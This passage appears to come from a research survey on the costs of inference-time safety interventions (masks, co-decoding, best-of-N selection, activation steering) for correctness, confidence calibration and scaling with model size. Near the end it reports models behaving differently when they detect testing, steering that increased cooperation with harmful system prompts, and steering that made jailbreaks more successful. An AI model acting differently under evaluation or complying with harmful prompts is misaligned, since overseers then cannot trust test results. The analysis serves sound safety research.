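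Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoGATE* that this rule accepts the expert's proposals more readily when the expert is less confident. Suppose the main model gives the secure function `snprintf` a probability of 0.2. If the expert proposes it with a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 0.4 and the program accepts it. If the expert gives it 0.9, the ratio is 0.22 and the program rejects it.

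The rule can also accept tokens that both models give a low probability. On unfamiliar code, an expert may spread its probability over many tokens and propose one that it gives only 0.01. If the main model gives that token 0.004, the ratio is again 0.4 and the rule accepts the token, although the main model would have chosen it only once in 250 tries. In code, such a token may well cause an error.

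CoGATE adds a confidence gate. The expert may propose a token only if its highest probability for any token exceeds a threshold, or if its probabilities are concentrated enough by another measure. A threshold of 0.5 would block the noisy proposal. But the original acceptance test still applies, so the program would still reject `snprintf` when the expert gives it a probability of 0.9. The gate is therefore better suited to protecting correctness than to getting secure suggestions accepted.

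On StarCoder-7B, the gate raised pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten programs works, by 2.9 points over CoSec+, an improved version of CoSec. It also raised the security score by 5.4 points. On CWEval, it raised the chance that at least one of ten programs was both secure and correct by 2.4 points, to 35.2 percent. These gains are relative to the older co-decoding method, so they don't show how much co-decoding reduces correctness compared with using the main model alone. A score based on ten attempts also overstates how well a method works for anyone who wants one reliable answer.

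### Choosing among several finished programs

Best-of-N sampling does not alter tokens as the model generates them. Kadam tested a version that writes four programs, discards those that fail the tests supplied with the task, and keeps the one in which code scanners find the fewest problems. On BaxBench, which tests complete web applications by attacking them, this raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct by 7 to 8 percentage points for three open models. For Claude Opus 5.5, the gain was 2 points, within the margin of error.

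Choosing among several programs is a hard baseline for more elaborate methods to beat. Kadam compared 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, including ten that act during decoding. All ten beat a single unassisted answer on the qualities they were designed to improve, but only three beat the baseline, and none did so by more than the margin of error on its main measure. Of the 29 techniques of all kinds that aimed at security, 23 produced fewer scanner warnings than the baseline, but only 6 produced more programs that were both secure and correct.

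Kadam's results also raise a doubt about how researchers measure lost correctness. On extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, 58 of the 66 techniques scored below a single unassisted answer. On programming contests held after the model's training ended, 57 scored above it, though all the differences were small enough to be noise. The models may have memorised solutions to the older problems, or their scores on those problems may already have been too high to rise much further.

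The TypeScript experiment used versions of those older problems. Its models scored well below the maximum, so a ceiling effect can't explain their losses. Memorisation might explain some of them, because a mask that blocks a memorised solution would do more harm on an old problem than on a new one. The `isPalindrome` failure would happen even on a new problem, because the checker rejects that way of writing a program.

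## Do these interventions distort a model's confidence?

Masks and logit penalties can change the confidence computed from a model's token probabilities even when its answer stays the same. Steering can change the confidence a model states in words by tens of percentage points. Almost no studies have tested whether safety steering does this by accident. The few published measurements cover a single honesty method and give conflicting results.

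Distorted confidence matters when software acts on it. Suppose a medical product shows patients any answer the model gives with over 80 percent confidence and sends the rest to a doctor. An intervention that raises the model's confidence in every answer would let more wrong answers reach patients, even if the model made no more mistakes.

### Two measures of calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

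$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gets 60 percent of its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its ECE is 0. If an intervention raises every confidence to 0.8 without changing any answers, accuracy stays at 60 percent and ECE rises to 0.2.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

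$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

In the same example it rises from 0.24 to 0.28. Lower is better for both measures.

ECE doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that is right half the time. If the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, its ECE is a perfect 0, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If it gives right answers 0.75 and wrong ones 0.25, it separates them perfectly, yet its ECE rises to 0.25. The Brier score, where lower is also better, correctly favors the second case, at 0.06 versus 0.25. ECE also depends on the number of bins, so scores from different papers aren't strictly comparable.

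### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Researchers either compute a model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens or ask the model to state it. After a long solution, token probability is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. A model that makes a mistake in its third line may be almost certain of the final number, because that number follows from the lines above it. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) makes this point about mathematical answers. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.68 to 0.75 for token confidence and 0.15 to 0.36 for stated confidence.

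The gap is much smaller when the answer is a single letter. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar ECE for stated and token confidence. Stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, and token confidence was usually higher.

The confidence a model states can be better calibrated than confidence computed from its token probabilities, yet less useful for catching errors. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared confidence methods on eleven models and five text-classification tasks. Confidence stated on a five-point scale was the best calibrated. But methods based on token probabilities gave a random right answer higher confidence than a random wrong one about 75 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Stated confidence and repeated sampling did so only 57 to 66 percent of the time.

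### What a mask does to token confidence

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, "no" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.6. A mask that allows only "yes" and "no" divides both probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so "yes" rises to 0.75. That is the correct probability of "yes" given that the next token is one of the two. It may or may not be a fair measure of the model's confidence, depending on what the tokens that held the other 0.6 meant.

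| Where the other 0.6 goes | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings such as "The answer is", which lead to "yes" three times in four | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| The same openings, but leading to "no" four times in five | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Other ways to write "no", such as "Not really" | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| "Unclear" or "It depends" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The value after masking is 0.75 in every row, but it is justified only in the first. In the second and third rows, the model would usually have answered "no" without the mask. In the last row, the mask hides doubt that the model would have expressed.

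The third row is an example of surface form competition, in which different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", divide its probability between them. The term comes from *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). Putting the permitted answers in the prompt reduces the problem, and so does a single worked example. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) showed that both steps move probability onto the listed answers, though accuracy doesn't always improve.

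Rescaling is also common in calibration research. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines a token confidence that counts only the answer letters, and uses it for its main results. A developer can keep the information lost in rescaling by recording the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling, here 0.4, alongside the rescaled confidence of 0.75.

When answers are longer than one token, multiplying the masked probabilities doesn't give the right conditional probability. In the earlier example of openings A and B, masking made the wrong output about four times as likely as retrying did. A developer with a short list of permitted answers can avoid this error by computing the model's full probability for each answer, then rescaling once at the end.

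Scoring a fixed set of possible answers worked well in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026). An activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's activations, which are added to its own. In the study, four oracles had to guess a secret word that another model had learned to hide. Scoring all 20 possible words gave higher accuracy than free text on every oracle, and the best separation of right from wrong answers. In free text, generic words such as "secret" had taken probability from the real answer. The method suits this task because the answer had to be one of the 20 words, whereas a safety mask rarely guarantees that the right answer is among the options it allows.

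Higher token probabilities under a mask aren't evidence of better calibration. Reddy and colleagues found that letting the model write a draft first raised the average token probability from 0.393 to 0.527, which they describe as improved confidence. But a wrong draft would also raise the probability of the wrong answer that follows from it.

### Penalties and choosing among answers

A logit penalty can make a model underconfident or overconfident. Suppose a greedy decoder picks a token with a probability of 0.9, and such tokens are right 90 percent of the time. Subtracting 2 from that token's logit lowers its probability to 0.55. The decoder still picks it, so accuracy doesn't change, but expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.35. If instead the right token has a probability of 0.6 and the same penalty falls on the only other candidate, at 0.4, the right token's probability rises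 to 0.92, and the answer again stays the same.

When a mask or penalty distorts the model's confidence in a single token, the developer can recover the original confidence from the logits computed before the mask or penalty was applied. This doesn't help if the intervention has already changed earlier text. Steering alters the activations that produce the logits, so recovering the unsteered confidence would take a second run of the model.

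Best-of-N sampling doesn't change each answer's token probabilities, but it changes which answer the user sees. As in the earlier maths example, the same 16 samples can give very high or very low accuracy, depending on the reward used to choose among them. The model's confidence in a typical sample is the same in both cases, so it can't be a good estimate of how likely the chosen answer is to be right.

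Selecting the most confident of several answers itself inflates confidence relative to accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and its confidence is spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.8, with no relation to correctness. Its average confidence is 0.6, so it looks well calibrated overall. Selecting the most confident of eight samples raises average confidence to 0.76, but accuracy stays at 60 percent.

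A developer can also estimate confidence by sampling several answers and counting how many agree. For free-text answers, Torrielli and colleagues got the best-calibrated confidence from agreement among 20 samples. In one pair of examples, an oracle's stated confidence was 100 percent for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement was 75 percent for the right one and 10 percent for the wrong one. But agreement describes the model's most frequent answer, so if a safety reward picks a different one, the developer has to measure how often the picked answers are right.

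### Steering confidence on purpose

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, steered two 3-billion-parameter models to state less confidence. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. To find a direction in the activations that corresponds to overconfidence, they replaced wrong answers with correct ones and recorded how the activations changed when the model gave its rating. They then subtracted a multiple of that direction from ten components of the model only while it gave its rating, so its answers couldn't change. The table shows results on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity.

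| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-3B: ECE | Qwen2.5-3B: Brier | Llama 3.2 3B: ECE | Llama 3.2 3B: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

By the Brier score, both models were best calibrated at a moderate steering strength of 0.5 and worse beyond it. Llama's ECE kept improving up to 0.6, but this may reflect the weakness in ECE that Subramani and colleagues describe. A model that is right 20 percent of the time and rates every answer at 20 percent would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, very close to Llama's scores at 0.6. At 0.8, Qwen's ECE and Brier score were identical, as you would expect from a model that is right 17 percent of the time and rates every answer at zero. Strong steering probably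 replaced overconfident ratings with ones that carried little information. The gains were smaller on MMLU, where ECE fell by about a third for Qwen and 57 percent for Llama.

Miao and Ungar choose a steering strength for each question instead of shifting confidence uniformly. They use a probe on the activations after the question to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. In a separate run, where the model states its confidence without solving the question, a steering vector moves that confidence to the probe's estimate. On competition mathematics, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. They describe this as a four- to sevenfold reduction, but these figures give a range of about three- to elevenfold.

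The experiment has the model solve the problem and rate its confidence in separate runs. When the model did both in one response, steering its confidence more strongly made it solve fewer problems. This matters for safety steering, which mostly acts on the whole response and so has no such separation.

These experiments show that steering can easily change a model's stated confidence. With the strongest settings in each direction, Mistral's average stated confidence on the same kind of mathematics problem ranged from 23 to 99 percent. But Zhao's and Miao's groups both built their vectors to change confidence, so their results don't show whether a refusal or honesty vector would change it too. It's plausible that one would, since steering often changes behaviours it wasn't aimed at, but the effect still needs to be measured.

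Gentler decoding-time methods seem to do little to reduce overconfidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested five, including a cautious system prompt and a form of contrastive decoding that compares a model's layers, on 4,422 questions. None removed more than 8.3 percent of the confident errors while keeping at least 97 percent of the right answers.

### Measurements under honesty steering

Two groups have come closest to testing directly whether these interventions distort confidence. They compared inference-time intervention, a method for making answers more truthful, with their own calibration methods, so neither had much reason to tune it carefully. The same intervention damaged general ability in all four models that Ding and colleagues tested.

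In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this method on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The table compares it with the unsteered model after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number to change the model's confidence without changing its answers. SciQ is a set of school science questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy (%), unsteered → steered | ECE, unsteered → steered |
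|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 66.5 → 66.9 | 0.066 → 0.061 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SciQ | 91.7 → 92.5 | 0.058 → 0.103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 60.1 → 58.5 | 0.057 → 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SciQ | 87.9 → 86.5 | 0.035 → 0.036 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 59.9 → 39.8 | 0.090 → 0.369 |
| Mistral 7B, SciQ | 86.7 → 57.2 | 0.076 → 0.210 |

Gemma's calibration barely changed on four of the five tests. On SciQ, its expected calibration error (ECE) nearly doubled while its accuracy rose slightly, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. Mistral lost much of its accuracy and also became badly calibrated. Its results varied widely between runs, with a spread of 0.27 around its ECE of 0.369 on MMLU. The baseline's confidence had been corrected, so the absence of that correction may explain some of the rise in ECE.

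Almost any crude damage to a model may worsen its calibration. When Ren and colleagues switched off a few randomly chosen attention heads in Llama, its MMLU accuracy fell to 21 percent, which is worse than guessing. The model still gave confident answers, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.43.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report what looks like the clearest case of distorted confidence. On RACE, a reading test, inference-time intervention left Mistral's accuracy at 61.4 percent while expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.032 to 0.120. The Brier score improved from 0.197 to 0.178, which can happen if confidence becomes worse calibrated on average but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.122, but on multiple-choice mathematics it rose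 from 0.202 to 0.759 as accuracy fell from 44.9 to 27.6 percent.

In these figures, steering multiplies ECE by almost exactly the same factor for all three models in the paper: 3.77 on mathematics, 3.03 on ARC-Challenge and 0.37 on HellaSwag. Separate runs on three different models would be very unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so the results can't count as three independent measurements. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is safer not to rely on any of them.

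There seem to be no published measurements of answer calibration before and after refusal or toxicity steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report expected calibration error (ECE) for their toxicity method on 600 human-labelled comments, but only for the gate that sets the steering strength. A well-calibrated gate helps keep harmless text from being steered too strongly, but it is not evidence about whether the steered model's confidence in its answers is sound.

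Torrielli and colleagues offer indirect evidence, since their oracles answer while a program adds vectors to their activations. Asking the oracles to state their confidence as a number gave no useful signal, and the largest oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Having them choose among five fixed labels such as "low" and "high", scored by the labels' probabilities, worked better. Steering may not have caused this pattern, since Torrielli and colleagues also see it in ordinary models. There is no unsteered baseline for comparison because an oracle can't do its task without the added vectors.

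Anyone who runs the missing test will have to account for refusals, because they can change ECE without changing the model's confidence in any answer. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.75, gets 90 percent of easy questions right and 60 percent of hard ones, and sees equal numbers of each. Its ECE is 0. If steering makes it refuse all the hard questions, accuracy on the rest is 90 percent while confidence is still 0.75, so ECE rises to 0.15. Comparing only the questions that the model answers both with and without steering removes this effect.

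A developer who finds a shift in confidence can often correct the average with little effort. In Ren and colleagues' tests, fitting a temperature on 40 questions took half a second. The temperature divides the logits, so for a two-way choice, a temperature of about 3.4 turns a confidence of 0.8 into 0.6. The developer has to fit the temperature with the intervention switched on, and a product that steers only some answers may need a separate temperature for those.

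## Do the costs grow or shrink with model size?

Published results show no consistent trend with model size. In two comparisons where steering had about the same effect on a smaller and a larger model, the larger model's scores dropped less on at least some tests, but neither comparison included a model with more than 9 billion parameters. Other interventions reduced performance as much in larger models as in smaller ones, or more.

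### Comparing models at the same gain in safety

Most size comparisons steer every model at the same strength and compare how much accuracy each one loses. This is misleading if a given strength has less effect on a larger model. Let $G_m(s)$ be the gain in safety when a developer steers model $m$ at strength $s$, and $L_m(s)$ the accuracy it loses. A fair comparison fixes a gain $g$, finds the strength $s_m$ that produces it in each model, and compares the losses there:

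$$L_m(s_m), \quad \text{where } G_m(s_m) = g$$

Suppose an intervention at strength 1 makes a small model refuse 20 more harmful requests in every hundred and lowers its GSM8K score by 2 points. At the same strength, a large model refuses only 8 more and its score falls by 1 point, half the small model's loss. If the gain in refusals is proportional to strength, the large model needs a strength of 2.5 to refuse 20 more. Its score then falls by 2.5 points if losses are also proportional to strength, or by 6.25 points if they grow with the square of strength, and either loss is larger than the small model's.

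Steering can't always raise every model's refusal rate by the same amount, since a model that already refuses 95 percent of harmful requests can't refuse 20 percentage points more. In that case it makes more sense to compare models at the same final refusal rate, which a large model might reach with little or no steering.

A small loss in performance also doesn't show that an intervention made the model safer. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by less than 5 percent, but made jailbreaks more successful.

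### Does steering have less effect on larger models?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested contrastive activation addition on the 7B, 13B and 70B chat versions of Llama 2 (B stands for billion parameters). They gave each model dangerous requests with two possible replies, a refusal and an agreement. They then added a refusal vector at one layer at a time and measured how far the probability of the right choice moved. The largest effect at any layer, $y$, fell as the parameter count $x$, in billions, went up:

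$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

The formula gives 0.21 at 7B, 0.09 at 13B and 0.08 at 70B, so nearly all of the decline occurs between 7B and 13B. It has three adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so no data are left to test it. Below about 2.3B it predicts a change in probability greater than 1, which is impossible. For models above 70B it predicts almost no further decline.

Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in a larger model weakens the steering vector's effect. They also found that steering away from refusal had more effect than steering towards it at every size, perhaps because safety training had already brought the models close to maximum refusal. If the larger models started closer to that maximum, steering could increase their refusals less, and some of the decline in its effect would reflect their training.

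Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, question whether comparisons across model sizes measure the same intervention in each model. They steered 17 models, from 0.6B to 72B parameters, towards concepts such as Paris and measured how much more likely words about Paris became relative to words about Tokyo. With raw steering coefficients, the effect seemed to grow with size in the Qwen3 family, the opposite of the Llama 2 result. But the raw vector's length varied from 12 to 27 percent of the activation's length, with no clear relation to model size, so the same coefficient was a different intervention in each model.

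Differences between model families can be far larger. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), the longest steering vectors had a length of about 1,150 in a Qwen-3 model and about 24 in a Llama-3.2 model of similar width.

Wu and colleagues corrected for this by making the added vector a fixed fraction $c$ of the activation's length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat d$$

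where $\hat d$ is the steering vector scaled to length one. They also chose the layer and strength on some concepts and measured the effect on others. In five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, the effect then rose by 0.31 per doubling of size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to +0.73. They found no significant trend but couldn't rule out a moderate increase. The range covers about 4.5 doublings, so the top of the interval would mean a total rise of 3.3, compared with an average effect of about 12.

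That interval accounts for variation between concepts but not between models. In order of size, the five models' average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. A straight line fitted to these averages has nearly the same slope, but the slope's 95 percent interval is about −3.7 to +4.3. Five models that differ this much are too few to detect a trend in either direction unless it is very steep.

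In the audit, the effect fell from 11.0 in Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 in the 70B version, which agrees with Ali and colleagues, but rose from 21.0 in Gemma-2-9B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. Wu and colleagues don't infer a trend from these figures, partly because they tried fewer layers and strengths on models of 24B and above and may have missed the best settings.

They also found that the effect of steering rises with strength only up to a point, then falls as the output deteriorates. If large models do respond less to steering, developers may not be able to compensate by steering harder.

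In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested five Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia suits this question unusually well because its developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. Billa counted a concept, such as whether a country is in Europe or Asia, as steerable if applying the model's final output step to an earlier layer produced the right word in more than 10 percent of prompts.

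| Pythia model | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable concepts, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average rise in the target word's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The number of steerable concepts grows with model size and then levels off. Billa reports that the actual effect of steering increased about 3.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the second-smallest model had already reached that level. This suggests that steering works poorly in very small models, not that it keeps improving with size.

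Steering can still be fully effective in larger models when researchers search for the right settings. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that in each of four larger models, at least one combination of layer and strength gave complete control over whether the model answered in English or Chinese.

The Llama 2, Qwen3 and Pythia experiments all measure how well steering works, not how much it lowers accuracy. Ali and colleagues leave that to future work, and suggest trying stronger vectors or steering several layers at once while monitoring the model's abilities.

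### What steering costs at different sizes

Larger models might lose less performance because their activations are wider. Two random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.021 for Gemma-2-2B (2,304 dimensions) and 0.016 for Llama 3.1 8B (4,096 dimensions). A steering vector should therefore overlap less with unrelated features in the wider model. But real features aren't random directions, and larger models probably store more features.

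Some of the best evidence comes from Li and colleagues' steering method, which is based on 20 safety principles. On 2,000 prompts, it removed nearly as many unsafe reasoning traces from the 7B version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (157) as from the 1.5B version (161). Across three ability tests, the smaller model lost an average of 5.7 points and the larger one 1.8. Most of this difference came from BigBench-Hard, and a change in answer format or length could have caused some of it. MiMo-7B, from another developer, lost 8.6 points, so the two 7B models differed more than the two DeepSeek models did.

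Yang and colleagues tested many steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but steered towards arbitrary concepts rather than safety. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The table shows three methods that learn their interventions from examples and had similar effects on both models. Each cell gives the change in score for the 2B model, then the 9B model.

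| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.31, 1.41 | 0.48, 0.20 | 0.07, 0.10 |
| LoReFT | 1.21, 1.23 | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.04, 0.13 |
| FLAS | 1.06, 1.15 | 0.67, 0.41 | 0.15, 0.18 |

With all three methods, the larger model's answers stayed more relevant but lost slightly more fluency. The advantage in relevance may have little to do with steering, because it also appeared when Yang and colleagues put the concept in the prompt instead. Relevance then fell by 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.04 on the 9B model. A larger model may be better at working an unrelated concept into a useful answer.

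The advantage also disappears in Yang and colleagues' overall measure of side effects, which averages eleven scores, including mathematics, knowledge and social bias. With A-PSR, the concept score rose by 1.20 on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. That is about 0.09 per point of concept score on both models. The two models are harder to compare for methods that act at a single layer, because Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both, which is 77 percent of the way through the 2B model but 48 percent of the way through the 9B model. This doesn't affect A-PSR, which acts at every layer.

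Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, avoid raw strengths by rotating activations. They choose a plane with two axes at right angles, $b_1$ and $b_2$, where $b_1$ is the refusal direction. The method takes the part of the activation that lies in this plane, $h_P$, and turns it to an angle $\theta$ without changing its length:

$$h' = h - h_P + \lVert h_P\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; b_1 + \sin\theta\; b_2)$$

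If $h_P$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so steering it to 0 degrees gives (5, 0) and steering it to 180 degrees gives (−5, 0).

The tests covered six models from 3B to 14B, at every tenth degree around the circle. Rotating every activation made both 3B models write incoherent text over a wide range of angles, while the 7B to 14B models stayed coherent throughout. An adaptive version, which rotates only activations that already point towards refusal, mostly fixed this. Even with the adaptive version, Qwen2.5-3B lost accuracy on all the benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees, while the other models largely kept theirs.

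Vu and Nguyen attribute the losses to interference between features, which they expect to be worse in small models. This explanation fits the results, but almost all of the range from 160 to 280 degrees points away from refusal, and a developer who wanted a safer model would steer to an angle near zero. Some of the loss on GSM8K came from formatting, because the model often found the right answer but didn't present it as the scoring program expected. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so losses of a few points in the larger models could have gone unnoticed.

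AlphaSteer's losses on long reasoning did not consistently shrink with model size. Across the four tests Zheng and colleagues ran, it lowered accuracy by an average of about 25 points on Qwen3-4B, 28 on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Qwen3-14B.

Size doesn't guarantee protection even at 70B, although activation capping caused no overall loss there. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B toward honesty with the target method, the model lost 16 MMLU points and also did worse on two tests of open-ended answers. With their mirror method, its MMLU score stayed within about 3 points at every strength they tried.

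### Masks and small experts

A mask is easier to compare across model sizes because it has no strength to adjust and forbidden tokens never appear, whatever the model. However, almost all the evidence comes from masks that enforce output formats rather than safety rules.

Reddy and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 with the same enforced format. The mask lowered accuracy by 26.4 percentage points for the 1.5B model, 27.6 for the 7B model and 23.2 for the 14B model. The drop in points varied little with size, but the 1.5B model lost 64 percent of its correct answers, compared with 39 percent for the 7B model and 33 percent for the 14B model.

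The TypeScript mask similarly hurt the larger Gemma model less. It lowered Gemma-2-2B's score by 3.7 points and Gemma-2-27B's by 2.8, or 10 and 4 percent of their correct programs. Qwen2.5-32B is larger than both but lost 10 points under the same mask, so the pattern did not hold across families. The 80B model in the settings-file experiment lost almost its entire score when a mask forbade an optional space.

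Comparisons between studies don't settle the question. Ray's models, all under 2B parameters, lost accuracy under a mask, while Nguyen and colleagues' models, from 1.7B to 27B, did not on average. But the tests also differed in format and scoring. Closed models mostly kept their accuracy under Lee and colleagues' masks. The main exception was GPT-5.4-nano, whose accuracy collapsed under XML.

Blending in a small expert could hurt performance more as the main model grows. In Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, the same small expert lowered Llama-2-7B's GSM8K score by 14 percent and Llama-2-13B's by 18 percent. A more capable model has more right answers that a weak expert can spoil. A developer can use a larger expert, but that takes more computation.

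### Test difficulty and training

Easy tests can make large models look more robust than they are. One way to adjust for this is to compare log-odds, which for an accuracy $a$ are

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If steering lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.5, a model with 95 percent accuracy falls to 92 percent, one with 50 percent falls to 38, and one with 5 percent falls to 3. The middle model loses the most percentage points, although the change in log-odds is the same for all three. Accuracy can therefore understate the loss both in a large model that solves nearly every problem and in a small one that solves almost none.

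Yang and colleagues suspect that this happened to their 2B model, since it may have failed many of the harder questions even without steering. They used only the easiest of the five levels in their mathematics benchmark, which makes that problem less likely for the small model but makes damage to the larger one harder to detect.

In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the mask lowered the log-odds by 1.39 at 1.5B, 1.16 at 7B and 0.98 at 14B. This suggests that the larger models were somewhat less affected, but the experiment covered only three sizes from one model family.

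Differences in training are harder to adjust for. Wu and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 models come from separate training runs, so a difference between two sizes may come from their data or training method. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much training can matter when size is fixed. Steering lowered the MMLU score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B by up to 5.2 points, while the instruction-trained version stayed within a quarter of a point of its original score over the same range of steering strengths. The paper suggests that instruction training gives a model more redundant representations, which steering in one direction disturbs less.

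A better experiment would use models of different sizes trained on the same data, as the Pythia models were, with questions chosen for each model so that all of them have about the same accuracy without steering. Researchers would then adjust the steering strength for each model until safety improved by the same amount in all of them.

### Evidence from the strongest models

The largest models in these steering experiments have 70 to 72 billion parameters. AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far the results would have to be extrapolated. A model with a trillion parameters would be almost four doublings beyond 72B, and in the Llama 2 experiment the effect of steering fell by more than half in less than one doubling. Parameter counts are also an imperfect guide, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each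 token.

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Gemma 2 from 2024, and both are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. If steering disrupts long chains of reasoning more than short answers, the greatest losses might appear on tasks that these older models can't do at all.

Cunningham and colleagues measured their streaming classifiers on a deployed frontier model, but those leave permitted answers unchanged and so reveal little about steering.

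In system cards, the reports that accompany new models, Anthropic describes steering its models during safety tests to suppress their internal signs of recognising that they are being tested. According to the result quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, this steering modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour in that model, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, and had limited effects on other evaluations. These results don't measure accuracy on mathematics or coding.

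Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, a large open-weight model from February 2026. According to the news site gentic.news, they steered at all layers at once and monitored scores on mathematics and on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, to check for catastrophic damage to the model. A model could pass such a check and still lose several points. They also reportedly found that control vectors changed the model's behaviour as much as the vectors designed to change it.

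Anthropic planned to use steering because it can make a model less capable. Willison (2026) quotes the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lists steering vectors among the methods for limiting the models' effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that these safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but this figure doesn't measure how much worse the answers would be. Users would not have known when the safeguards were applied. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers objected.
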